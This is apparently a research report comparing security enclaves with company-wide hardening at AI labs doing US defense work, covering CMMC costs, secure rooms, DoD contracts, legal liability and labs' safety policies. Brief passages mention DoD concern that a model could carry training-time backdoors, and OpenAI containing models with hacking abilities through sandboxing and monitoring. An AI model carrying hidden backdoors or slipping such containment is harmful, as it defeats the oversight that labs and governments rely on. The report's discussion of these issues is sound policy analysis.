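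An air-gapped installation does not improve security at the data centers where Google trains Gemini. Google's unclassified government services come closer to a company-wide upgrade. Amazon and Microsoft built separate cloud regions for government customers, whereas Google's Assured Workloads adds software controls to its commercial data centers. Google therefore had to bring a lot of shared infrastructure up to the government's standard, including buildings and machines that serve ordinary customers.

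Some of that work may help protect Gemini's weights if Google trains and stores them on infrastructure with the same controls, but Google does not say whether it does. The approval applies to specified cloud services, and an internal system for AI researchers may run in the same building under quite different access rules.

### xAI

Less public information is available about xAI than about the other labs. The company agreed in February 2026 to allow its Grok models to be used in classified systems, according to an Axios report cited by Warren (2026), a US senator's letter asking Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth for details of the DoD's AI agreements. Grok became available on GenAI.mil at IL5 on August 31 under the name Starshield AI. Starshield is SpaceX's brand for its government satellite business, so SpaceX may be running the defense version of Grok through a unit that already works with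 the military.

SpaceX also launches classified satellites, so it must have cleared staff and secure sites. xAI could have gained access to both when it joined SpaceX. But a clearance for launch work does not automatically extend to the data centers where xAI trains Grok, and neither SpaceX nor the DoD has described any change to security at those data centers.

### The classified-network agreements of May 2026

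On May 1, 2026, the War Department announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Each will provide resources to deploy its technology on IL6 and IL7 networks. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reports that OpenAI and SpaceX had already deployed their tools within the department.

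The announcement omitted most details about how the companies divide up the security work. Breaking Defense found that some companies already had contracts while others were still finalizing details, and that the DoD did not disclose start dates or payments. It is not public which company hosts which model, or whether all eight need their own facility clearances.

The eight companies probably have very different roles. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run clouds that can host other companies' models. NVIDIA is mainly a chipmaker but also publishes models. Warren wrote in July that Reflection, a startup, had not publicly released a model. Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the DoD's AI work, said the group included open-source models, presumably those of NVIDIA and Reflection. Once a developer releases such a model, anyone can download its weights, so there is little point in still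 guarding the training cluster against theft. The developer would still have to protect the weights until release and prevent tampering.

Warren complained that the DoD had told Congress almost nothing about the contracts except that they allow lawful operational use on classified systems. She requested the full text of all eight. She asked mainly about surveillance, autonomous weapons and the DoD's testing of models, and did not ask specifically how the companies protect model weights at their own sites.

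### What the released contract records show

The July 2025 agreements are better documented. The DoD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. In September 2026, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described more than 400 pages of contract records obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The records cover all four agreements and later amendments, but the government heavily redacted many of them.

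All four agreements provide for the labs and the DoD to share information. The labs give the DoD access to their best models and brief it on how the models perform, where the technology is heading and what risks the next models might bring. In return, the labs may receive datasets for testing models on DoD tasks, briefings on military missions and threats, and the department's plans for adopting AI. The briefings take place in both classified and unclassified settings. Engineers and policy experts from the labs also take part in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations.

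These exchanges could bring more of a lab into scope than the hosting arrangements do. Suppose the DoD gives the fictional lab a test dataset that counts as CUI. The researchers who evaluate new models are best placed to use it, and their tools are in the research environment. If they copy the dataset there, they may bring that environment into scope. The lab can avoid this by running the tests inside its enclave. The contracts also refer to "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for fields such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity, which suggests that the DoD expected its feedback to influence how the labs develop their models. The records do not show whether any lab has put DoD data on its research systems.

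The classified briefings require cleared people and approved rooms, which can belong to the government. The Intercept does not report any clause that sets a security level for a lab's own training or research systems. This is weak evidence that no such clause exists, because the redactions are extensive. The amended agreements list additional deliverables for the labs, but the government redacted the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

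Of the released contracts, only an OpenAI amendment dated February 27, 2026 covers a deployment on classified networks. It provides for OpenAI engineers to work within the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or field. This matches OpenAI's public statement that its cleared engineers would help the government. The amendment's "System Oversight" section is fully redacted. The Intercept found no such section in the xAI and Google documents, but it was still waiting for records of those companies' classified deployments, so this is not yet a useful comparison.

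The DoD and OpenAI say that two of the OpenAI documents are drafts the government released by mistake. One of them, labeled P00003, includes a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that OpenAI says it rejected this language and that the final agreement does not include it. Several facts cast doubt on these accounts. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, none of the documents is marked as a draft, and another record shows that both parties signed an expanded P00003 on February 6. A government lawyer also confirmed that the document was the executed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Until the DoD releases a version that it accepts as final, P00003 is not good evidence of what OpenAI agreed to.

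### How the DoD moved off Anthropic's models

Anthropic lost its place on the DoD's classified networks in a dispute over how the military could use Claude. Starting in fall 2025, the DoD insisted on a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to most uses but refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk. A DoD memorandum of March 5 gave the department 180 days, until about September 1, to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems.

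The DoD almost met that deadline. According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), Michael told reporters on September 10 that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The department had moved the work on Palantir's systems, including the Maven targeting and intelligence platform, months earlier. Michael said Maven users were now working with Grok and newer versions of ChatGPT.

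This suggests that a hosted model is fairly easy to replace. The model inside Palantir's platform changed while the platform stayed in place. The hosting companies already had the cloud, the secure sites and the connections to military data, so a new lab did not have to build its own.

The 90% figure comes from an official who had pushed for the change and was defending it while Anthropic's lawsuits were in progress, and he did not explain how he measured it. The remaining 10% may have been the hardest to move. The government also remained interested in Anthropic's strongest model, Mythos, which has advanced cyber capabilities. The National Security Agency began deploying it in about April, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A lab may be much harder to replace if its model can do something that no rival's can.

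If labs are replaceable, the DoD has leverage over them, which it could use to demand better security for training clusters. In this dispute, it used that leverage to seek broader rights to use the models. Michael's memorandum justifying the designation did warn that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors, which could be introduced during training. Measures such as inspecting the training systems could have addressed part of that concern, but the court found nothing in the record about which less intrusive measures the DoD had considered. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model.

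The courts have split because the DoD used two different laws. On August 27, the California court ruled that the first designation was unlawful and was retaliation for Anthropic's criticism. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation, which rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, reports that the vote was two to one and that Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. The second designation stands for now, but as of November 20, Morse expected the full court to take the case.

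### Signs of company-wide compliance

The best public sign of security work outside an enclave is a letter about Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's ordinary product for large organizations. Anthropic says an outside assessor has attested that the product meets NIST SP 800-171, the requirements for protecting CUI. Claude Enterprise is not a separate government service, so Anthropic must have applied the requirements to at least some of the systems that serve its commercial customers. Those systems would correspond to the fictional lab's commercial serving zone.

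The attestation may cover little beyond that zone. Anthropic shares the attestation letter only under a nondisclosure agreement, so the public cannot see which systems the assessor examined. A lab can meet the requirements for the servers that handle customers' documents without including the cluster that produced the model. The letter refers to Revision 3 of the NIST requirements, while the DoD still enforces Revision 2. A defense contractor that stores CUI with a cloud provider also generally needs the provider to meet FedRAMP's Moderate standard or an equivalent, which the attestation may not establish.

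CMMC status is harder to check because the DoD keeps contractors' results in a database that is not public. A lab that has not announced a certification may still have one. Others may not need certification. If Amazon or Palantir hosts the model and handles all the CUI, the lab may have no CUI to protect.

Job advertisements for facility security officers would be weak evidence of wider change, since every company with a facility clearance must have one. An advertisement for cleared engineers to run the main training cluster would be much stronger evidence, because a cluster that holds only commercial data doesn't need them. Accredited rooms (SCIFs) at a lab's offices would also be weak evidence, because a lab can use them for briefings and video calls with the DoD without connecting them to the computers its researchers use.

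## When is a separate enclave cheaper than upgrading the whole company?

An enclave is usually cheaper for an AI lab when only a small share of its staff do defense work. It costs a lot per user, but a company-wide upgrade adds costs for every employee, and the largest may be lost research time. In the fictional lab, where 150 of 4,000 staff do defense work, the enclave would cost about $29 million a year and the upgrade about $80 million. These amounts are illustrative because official estimates cover only some of the costs.

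### The costs on each side

| Cost | Enclave | Company-wide upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Networks and computers | A second set for defense staff | Changes to the existing systems |
| Software and security tools | Extra licenses for enclave users, who often keep their ordinary accounts too | Licenses and tools for every employee |
| Accredited rooms | Necessary for classified work | Also necessary for classified work |
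| Staff | Cleared employees, and administrators for a second environment | Training for everyone, and a larger monitoring team |
| Boundary | Constant upkeep, and checks on whatever crosses it | None for CUI, but classified systems still need one |
| Assessment | Fewer systems, but close testing of the boundary | Many more systems |
| Lost time | Slower updates and transfers for enclave users | New restrictions on everyone's work, including researchers' |

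People tend to underestimate the cost of an enclave's boundary. According to *CMMC Level 2 Enclave vs Enterprise*, a guide from GraVoc, which sells compliance services, assessors test the firewall rules and connections in both directions instead of relying on the company's description. The company also has to keep an inventory of its CUI, diagrams of how data moves, and often a separate incident response plan for the enclave.

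The boundary can also shift without anyone deciding to move it. ISACA describes engineers making a series of changes that each seem sensible, until the security plan no longer matches the enclave and fixing the mismatch becomes a project in itself. It recommends that a change control board review every system change and every new vendor in advance. In an enclave, the board would review a few systems that change slowly, but company-wide it would also have to review the tools researchers use, which may change every day.

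Software in an enclave also tends to lag behind, because updates such as Anthropic's replacement models need testing before they are installed. These delays are hard to account for in a budget, but they matter because a model can be out of date within months.

### The DoD's estimates for CMMC

The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the rule that established the program, gives the most detailed official cost figures. For a company that is not a small business, the DoD estimates that a Level 2 certification costs $112,345, including about $52,000 for outside assessors. Annual confirmations bring the three-year total to $117,768. A Level 2 self-assessment, the most that program managers may ask for during the current suspension, costs an estimated $43,403.

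These estimates don't include the cost of meeting the 110 security requirements, which is likely to be far higher than the cost of the assessment. The DoD excluded it because its contractors have had to meet the requirements since the end of 2017. Several companies objected that this made the estimates too low. The DoD's reasoning makes sense for an established contractor, which should already have spent the money, but an AI lab may be applying the requirements to its systems for the first time.

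Level 3 adds 24 requirements meant to protect CUI from skilled attackers with large resources, and the DoD expects only a small subset of contractors to need it. The DoD's estimate for Level 3 does include the engineering work. For a larger company, the estimate is $21.1 million in one-time engineering costs and $4.12 million a year after that, or about $8.3 million a year if the company spreads the one-time cost over five years.

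These figures are not enough to decide between an enclave and a company-wide upgrade. The Department of Defense acknowledges that the cost of Level 2 depends on the size and complexity of the "enterprise or enclave under assessment", but it does not estimate the two separately. It also declined to require enclaves or explain how to set them up because, it said, the decision is different for each company. The assessment itself, however, is a minor expense for a large lab. Even if certifying the whole company cost ten times the department's estimate, the lab would pay about $1.1 million every three years.

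### The cost of secure rooms

A SCIF costs more than an ordinary office because it needs soundproofing, sometimes shielding against electronic eavesdropping, and security staff to watch the construction. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) gave military planners a way to estimate the extra cost as a percentage of the price of ordinary office space. In its example of a 7,500-square-foot SCIF in a headquarters building in the United States, construction added 80% to that price and security staff added 90%, or about $3.2 million in total. The percentages were higher for rooms under 5,000 square feet, and full shielding added another 80%.

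The guidance expired in 2014, and building costs have risen since then. The DoD's current guide, the Unified Facilities Supplement *Programming Cost Estimates for Military Construction* (2026), gives an example price of $503 a square foot for a large office building. Its adjustment for smaller buildings raises that to about $620 a square foot for a 7,500-square-foot building. At that price and the 2012 percentages, the same SCIF would cost about $12.5 million, including the office space, or about $16 million with full shielding.

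That calculation could be too low or too high. The government tightened its SCIF standards in March 2025, and Bisnow's *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges* reports that lawyers at Holland & Knight called the construction changes the largest in 15 years. The new standards include stronger protection against radio signals, which the 2012 percentages may not fully cover. But a lab would probably convert part of an existing office instead of constructing a military building. *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*, an article in the trade magazine Area Development, gives a range of $350 to $1,000 a square foot, or $2.6 million to $7.5 million for the same space.

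Even $16 million is only $1.6 million a year over ten years, so the cost of secure rooms is unlikely to decide the matter for a large lab. Timing may be a bigger problem. According to Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026), building and accrediting a SCIF can take several years, and companies may have to invest millions before they know whether they have won the work. A lab can reduce that risk by renting space in a shared SCIF. It can also let companies that already have classified facilities host its model, as Anthropic did, although it will pay for those facilities indirectly through the hosts' fees or share of the contract.

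### A worked example

Suppose the fictional lab's enclave has a fixed cost of $20 million a year, plus $60,000 a year for each user. The fixed cost covers the networks, the rooms and the people who maintain them. With 150 users, the enclave costs $20 million plus $9 million, or $29 million a year.

The company-wide upgrade costs $10,000 a year per employee for tools, monitoring, training and assessment, which comes to $40 million for the lab's 4,000 staff. It also takes up 2% of everyone's working time, which is worth another $40 million on a payroll of $2 billion. The total cost is $80 million a year.

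All these inputs are illustrative, and none comes from a real lab. The official figures offer only a rough check on the enclave's fixed cost. The DoD's Level 3 estimate comes to about $8.3 million a year, and the secure rooms might add $1 million to $2 million. That would leave about $10 million of the fixed cost, enough to employ 20 people at the lab's average pay of $500,000. But the Level 3 estimate is for unclassified systems, and a classified network could cost much more.

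The enclave becomes the more expensive choice once it has enough users. The break-even number is the cost of the company-wide upgrade minus the enclave's fixed cost, divided by the enclave's cost per user:

($80 million − $20 million) ÷ $60,000 = 1,000 users

The upgrade would therefore be cheaper only if at least a quarter of the lab's staff had to work in the enclave. This threshold depends heavily on how much working time the upgrade takes up.

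| Working time lost company-wide | Annual cost of the upgrade | Break-even number of enclave users |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40 million | About 330 |
| 2% | $80 million | 1,000 |
| 5% | $140 million | 2,000 |
| 10% | $240 million | About 3,670 |

The 10% case represents stricter controls than the CUI rules require, such as the controls on researchers proposed to protect weights from the most capable states. In that case, the enclave stays cheaper until about 92% of the staff use it.

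### Why lost research time matters so much

Security tools cost about the same for a researcher as for a receptionist, but the researcher's time costs the lab far more. At average pay of $500,000, each 1% of working time lost costs the lab $5,000 a person, or $20 million a year across the company. Losing 2%, which is about 48 minutes in a 40-hour week, costs as much as all the tools, monitoring and training. Losing 10%, or four hours a week, costs five times as much.

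Researchers could easily lose that much time. They may have to wait for approval to try a new software library, or request access to a saved version of a model and then work on a slower, locked-down machine. The loss may also exceed the researchers' pay for that time, because expensive chips can sit idle while they wait, and a delayed model starts earning revenue later.

The Department of Defense (DoD) estimates do not cover this kind of cost. For a Level 2 certification, the DoD counts about 660 hours of the company's own staff time, almost all of it for preparing for the assessment, taking part in it and reporting the results. In the fictional lab, 2% of everyone's time is about 160,000 hours a year. The DoD also assumes much lower hourly labor costs. The most expensive employee in its estimate is a director at about $190 an hour, while the average employee of the fictional lab costs about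 $250.

No one seems to have published a measurement of how much research time a frontier lab would lose to a company-wide upgrade. The 2% and 10% figures are guesses, and the true figure could be close to zero if the controls are well designed. A lab could estimate the loss without upgrading the whole company, for example by applying the controls to one research team for a few months and comparing its output with that of similar teams.

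### What would overturn the result

For 150 users, the enclave is cheaper whether or not lost time is counted, because the upgrade's tools and monitoring alone cost $40 million, more than the enclave's $29 million. Only a much cheaper upgrade or a much more expensive enclave would reverse the result.

The upgrade would be much cheaper for a lab that already had strong security. The comparison should include only the extra spending that the defense requirements cause, and the lab may already have paid for monitoring, locked-down laptops and access controls to protect its weights. If the remaining work cost $3,000 a person and 0.5% of working time, the upgrade would cost $22 million a year, less than the enclave. Ignyte, another compliance firm, notes that a company that already meets similar standards may need only a few small changes to bring everything up to CMMC.

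Ignyte also argues that company-wide security is mostly an up-front investment, while an enclave has ongoing duplicate costs. If so, the example overstates the cost of the upgrade in later years. But that cost would have to fall a long way for the upgrade to be cheaper. At $4,000 a person and 1% of working time after the first year, it would still be $36 million a year.

The example also adds the cost of lost working time to the upgrade but assumes that the enclave's $60,000 per user already includes it. If strict controls take up 10% of working time, they probably do so inside the enclave too, which would add $50,000 per user. The break-even number of enclave users would then fall from about 3,670 to 2,000. With 2% lost time, it would fall from 1,000 to about 860. In both cases, the enclave would still be cheaper for a lab with 150 defense staff.

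Classified work, by contrast, raises the break-even number, because a company-wide upgrade does not replace accredited rooms and networks. If $10 million of the enclave's fixed cost is for classified facilities that the lab would need even after a company-wide upgrade, the upgrade option costs $90 million in total, and break-even rises to about 1,170 users.

A more fundamental objection is that the upgrade would also give some protection to the training cluster and the research environment, which the enclave might not. In the example, the lab would pay $51 million a year more for that protection. If a theft of its weights would cost the lab $1 billion, the upgrade would be worth the extra money only if it cut the annual chance of theft by at least about five percentage points. CUI-level controls might not achieve that against a capable state. This calculation leaves out the harm that a stolen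 model could do to people outside the lab.

### Who pays for the security?

The approach that costs less overall is not always cheaper for the lab, because the DoD may pay part of the cost. The DoD's share depends mainly on the type of contract.

Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the contractor's allowable costs, usually with a fee on top. Federal procurement rules allow a cost if, among other conditions, it is reasonable and allocable to the contract, which broadly means that the contract benefits from it. The Department of Defense left these rules unchanged when it introduced CMMC, so ordinary security costs can qualify. A contractor charges costs incurred for one contract directly to that contract. It puts shared costs, such as a company-wide monitoring system, into overhead and spreads them across all its business.

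Cost recovery favors an enclave at a mostly commercial lab. Suppose defense work makes up 2% of the fictional lab's business, all under cost-reimbursement contracts. The enclave serves only those contracts, so the lab could recover up to the full $29 million. The company-wide upgrade serves the whole business, so the lab could charge the DoD for only about 2% of the $40 million it spends on tools and monitoring, or $800,000. It could recover almost none of the cost of lost research time, because it books that time as ordinary salaries for commercial work. After recovery, the enclave could cost the lab almost nothing, while the upgrade would cost it more than $79 million a year.

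The same rules would let a traditional contractor that does 90% of its business under such contracts recover about $36 million of the $40 million. If the new controls slowed its engineers down, the government would also pay for most of their extra hours. Such a company has much less financial reason to keep its security boundary small.

Recovering compliance costs can also be slow. Companies that commented on the CMMC rule worried that they would have to pay up front and could not recover the money fast enough through higher overhead rates. The delay would be a serious problem for a small supplier but probably a minor one for a large AI lab.

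Under a fixed-price contract, the DoD pays the agreed price whatever the work costs the lab. The government usually buys commercial products this way, and many OTAs pay fixed amounts when the company reaches agreed milestones. The lab has to recover its security costs through the price, and it keeps any money it saves. In response to complaints about cost, the DoD wrote that the expense of handling its information "needs to be built into each organization's business model".

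A lab may find it hard to raise its price enough to cover a company-wide upgrade. Each of the DoD's July 2025 agreements with AI labs was capped at $200 million. If the fictional lab earned all of that over two years, the enclave would cost 29% of the revenue and the company-wide upgrade 80%. A competitor with an enclave could also underbid a lab that tried to charge the DoD for the whole upgrade.

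The lab could instead recover the cost from its commercial customers, since the upgrade would also protect their data. The $80 million is 1% of commercial sales of $8 billion a year. Banks and hospitals might accept slightly higher prices for better security, and some might require it. But the lab would then be upgrading mainly because commercial customers were willing to pay, rather than because of the defense contract.

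For a mostly commercial lab, both cost-reimbursement and fixed-price contracts favor the enclave. Under cost reimbursement, the lab can pass on a larger share of the cost of an enclave than of a company-wide upgrade. Under a fixed price, the lab keeps what it saves by building the enclave instead. An OTA could change this if the DoD agreed to pay separately for security work outside the enclave.

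### When an enclave becomes the more expensive choice

An enclave can become more expensive than a company-wide upgrade if the lab's defense business grows. With 1,200 users, the fictional lab's enclave would cost $92 million a year, $12 million more than upgrading the whole company. GraVoc advises companies to consider how many of their staff handle CUI and how much of their revenue depends on it. In its example, a 15-person manufacturer where everyone works on defense contracts has no reason to build a separate enclave.

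A lab may also have to satisfy several sets of rules at once, for example if it handles CUI for the DoD, sells a cloud service to civilian agencies under FedRAMP and holds export-controlled data for another customer. Ignyte points out that CMMC and FedRAMP do not recognize each other's approvals, so a company with an enclave for one must either expand it or build another. If each enclave had a fixed cost of $20 million, four of them would cost the fictional lab $89 million a year, even with only 150 users in total. A company-wide upgrade could be cheaper if it met most of the requirements of all four sets of rules.

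That argument is weaker for classified work, since a company-wide upgrade would not replace the classified enclaves. A lab can still save money by combining enclaves. According to *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire*, from the Society of American Military Engineers, most accrediting officials prefer a building to have as few separately accredited areas as possible, which simplifies construction and monitoring. But programs can be hard to put in one room if their staff aren't allowed to see each other's information.

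Frequent transfers across the boundary can also cancel out the savings. Each one may require staff to prepare the files, scan them, get approval and record what crossed. At 150 users, the enclave saves the fictional lab $51 million a year, and transfers would cancel that out only if they took about 27 hours a week per user. That is hardly plausible unless they also delayed many people outside the enclave. At 600 users, the enclave saves only $24 million a year, and transfers would cancel that out if they took about three hours a week per user.

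Most labs' current arrangements need few transfers into or out of the enclave, but a lab that regularly trained models on government data would need more. Researchers would need to bring in new methods and code, and they would want to take their results out. They might also have to repeat experiments inside and outside the enclave, because information learned inside could not always leave.

Growth could favor either approach. Ignyte recommends company-wide security for fast-growing businesses because adding a new employee is easier when everyone follows the same rules. But AI labs also grow by building data centers and sometimes by merging with other companies. The Department of Defense says changes such as network expansions and mergers may require a new CMMC assessment, but adding equipment within an existing boundary does not. A lab that brought its whole company into scope might therefore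 need new assessments more often than one with a small, stable enclave.

A lab that makes the wrong choice may pay for both approaches. GraVoc has seen contractors discover halfway through building an enclave that CUI reached more of the business than they had thought. They then had to expand the enclave or start again with a different approach. GraVoc therefore advises companies to trace every path CUI takes, including email, printed documents and shared cloud storage, before they decide. A lab should also trace the test datasets, feedback and error logs that the DoD might send to its researchers.

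## What besides cost pushes a lab towards one approach or the other?

Besides cost, most of the pressures towards an enclave come from defense work. Few foreign researchers can get access to classified information, some staff object to military work, and a lab is legally liable for what it tells the DoD about its security. The pressures towards company-wide hardening mostly come from other sources, such as the risk of theft, commercial customers and the labs' own safety policies. An enclave is also easier to agree on inside a company, because company-wide hardening would impose tighter controls on units that don't earn the defense revenue.

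### Citizenship

Under the industrial security rule, only US citizens can hold a clearance. The government can grant a foreign national limited access if a contract urgently needs a rare skill and no suitable citizen is available, but only up to the secret level. These limits exclude much of a typical lab's research staff. Labs do not appear to publish their researchers' citizenship, so the best available evidence is Thiergart's informal 2025 estimate that a very high proportion are not US citizens.

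A lab can't solve this by hiring only citizens. The Immigration and Nationality Act generally bars US employers from rejecting refugees and many permanent residents because they aren't citizens, unless a law or government contract requires citizenship for the job. With an enclave, the lab can limit the citizenship requirement to the jobs that need it. Suppose 1,000 of the fictional lab's 4,000 staff are researchers, and half of those researchers are foreign nationals. If the lab put classified data in its research environment, it would have to exclude about 500 researchers from that environment.

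The rules for CUI are looser and do not generally require citizenship. However, some CUI is marked as off-limits to foreign nationals, and export rules restrict some technical data to citizens, permanent residents and a few other groups.

These limits all depend on which data people can see, not on how well it is secured. The fictional lab could bring its research environment up to the CUI standard, or well beyond it, and keep all its foreign researchers, as long as the restricted data stayed elsewhere. Citizenship is therefore a strong reason to keep government data in an enclave but a weak reason to leave security on other systems as it is.

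### Staff objections

Some employees do not want to work for the military, or will do so only on certain terms. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the DoD. The letter and a user boycott were part of a backlash that led OpenAI to amend its DoD agreement within days. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions" about military use.

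An enclave lets a lab staff its defense work with volunteers, so objectors never have to handle a military request. But the dispute was about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and an enclave doesn't limit those uses. The model inside it is also a copy of the one the objectors helped train.

A company-wide upgrade could cause a different kind of resentment. Researchers who dislike the contract would have to accept monitored laptops and slower approvals that seem to them to be for the DoD's benefit. They would probably accept the same controls more readily if they saw them as protection against theft.

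### Liability for false statements

The False Claims Act lets the government recover triple its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. It covers claims "under a contract or otherwise", so a lab with an OTA is not exempt. A company can break this law without suffering a breach, for example by requesting payment after falsely reporting that it meets the CUI requirements. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of the money recovered.

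Two aerospace companies settled cases of this kind in fall 2026. In September, Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518 over cybersecurity requirements in a DoD contract, according to *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (Justice Department, 2026). In November, ILC Dover agreed to pay $13 million. *ILC Dover Agrees to Pay Record High $13 Million* (Whistleblower Law Collaborative, 2026), by the whistleblower's lawyers, calls this a record for a cybersecurity case under the act. *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (Starks, 2026) reports that ILC Dover did not admit liability in the settlement and that its parent company said it had already fixed the problems.

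A leading AI lab could easily afford either payment, but the possible damages are much larger. If a court found that a $200 million agreement had been worthless to the government because of the lab's false statements, triple damages would come to $600 million.

A lab takes on more risk as it declares more systems compliant. ISACA notes that assessors check a company's CUI environment against 320 objectives, and a larger environment gives the company more chances to get one wrong. It also gives more employees enough inside knowledge to become whistleblowers. The risk is especially high in research, where tools change so often that an accurate compliance statement may be false a few weeks later.

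An enclave carries its own legal risk, because the lab is telling the DoD that CUI stays inside it. If managers know that researchers have been copying files out, that statement is false too.

The act punishes false statements, and weak security alone does not violate it. A lab can therefore certify only its enclave and still harden its other systems voluntarily. Lawyers have good reason to recommend a small certified boundary, but the act gives them no reason to oppose better security outside it.

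### Separate legal entities

A contract binds the company that signs it, so a lab that sells through a subsidiary, as OpenAI and Google do, can keep many audit and reporting duties away from the parent. Labs divide other legal duties in the same way. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law on frontier AI and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for the European Union's code of practice.

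Using a subsidiary doesn't fully protect the parent company. The False Claims Act also applies to anyone who causes another company to make a false claim, so a parent that gave its subsidiary false information about security could be liable. And if the parent's engineers handled CUI for the subsidiary, the security requirements would probably apply to the parent's systems too.

Liability can also stay with a business that changes owners. Honeywell Aerospace was a segment of Honeywell International until it became a standalone company in June 2026, according to *Aerospace Firm Settles DoD False Claims Case* (gHale, 2026). Less than three months later, it settled a False Claims case, presumably over conduct from before the split.

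A subsidiary tends to reinforce an AI lab's technical separation. The subsidiary receives a copy of the model, while the parent keeps the training cluster and has no DoD contract that mentions the cluster.

### Theft, customers and the lab's own models

A lab has to guard its weights and research methods against theft whether or not it sells to the DoD, and it keeps most of both outside the enclave.

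Business customers also care about the systems that handle their data. OpenAI says its security program covers model weights, training data and customer data. Outside auditors check the program under SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two standards that large customers often ask their suppliers to meet. Cyber insurers typically ask about basic measures such as multi-factor login and backups. Demands from customers and insurers mainly improve security in office systems and in the systems that serve models to customers. There is no public evidence that an insurer has set conditions for how a lab guards its weights.

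Security teams have a practical reason to prefer a single environment. They have one set of tools to update, and they can follow an intruder from an office laptop to the training cluster without switching between monitoring systems.

In 2026, labs also began to harden their research systems against their own models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to early evidence that its upcoming Astra model had dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that type on hold. It also isolated software that runs model-written code, restricted internet connections and reduced the standing access rights of employees and programs. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to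 the computing power the models use while running.

OpenAI acknowledged that its security changes brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Many of them were meant to contain a model, but reduced access rights and better security logs also hinder a human thief. This is one of the clearest public examples of a lab hardening its research environment, and OpenAI does not mention a defense contract among its reasons.

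### What the labs' safety policies promise

By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In them, the companies explain how they will assess severe risks from their models and what security measures and other safeguards they will use. The policies were voluntary at first but have since become a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out.

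The table compares the current policies of three labs.

| Lab | Current documents | Systems covered | Attackers | How firm the promise is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026); Frontier Safety Roadmap (October 2026) | Internal systems across the company, including weights, training and its own data centers | Most attackers now; the best-resourced ones as a future threat | A promise to maintain current protections; further improvements are public goals |
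| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025); Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Weights, training data and customer data; extra safeguards during development for the most dangerous models | "External and internal adversaries", with no level of skill given | Required practices, but no stated level of protection |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Weights of models that reach certain levels of capability | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups; stronger attackers for models that speed up or automate AI research | Recommended levels, which Google can adjust |

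Anthropic's plans cover the most systems. By July 2027, it aims to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements throughout its internal systems. By January 2027, it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work, which AI will search for signs of intruders and disloyal insiders. In October, it added goals for the physical security of data centers because it is building more of its own.

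Anthropic grades its own performance against these targets. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends roughly SL4 security for the whole industry once models can automate AI research or replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological and chemical weapons, but the company declines to commit to that level on its own. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the critic thezvi objects that Anthropic now judges for itself whether its safety arguments are good enough.

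Anthropic has also narrowed its promises about insiders. Its main security standard originally didn't have to stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. According to Anthropic (2026), a revision in May 2025 extended this exclusion to sophisticated insiders in general and to any insiders whom a state had compromised. An employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service is an obvious threat to a lab's weights.

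Google DeepMind is the most specific about attackers. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks or with weapons such as biological ones. This is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The framework recommends SL3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress and SL4 for models that can fully automate AI research teams. But it calls for SL4 only if the whole field adopts it, and it rejects higher levels for cyber models partly because of the "costs to innovation".

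Google DeepMind adopts RAND's security goals but not its lists of measures, so promising SL3 does not commit Google to the CUI requirements that RAND includes at that level.

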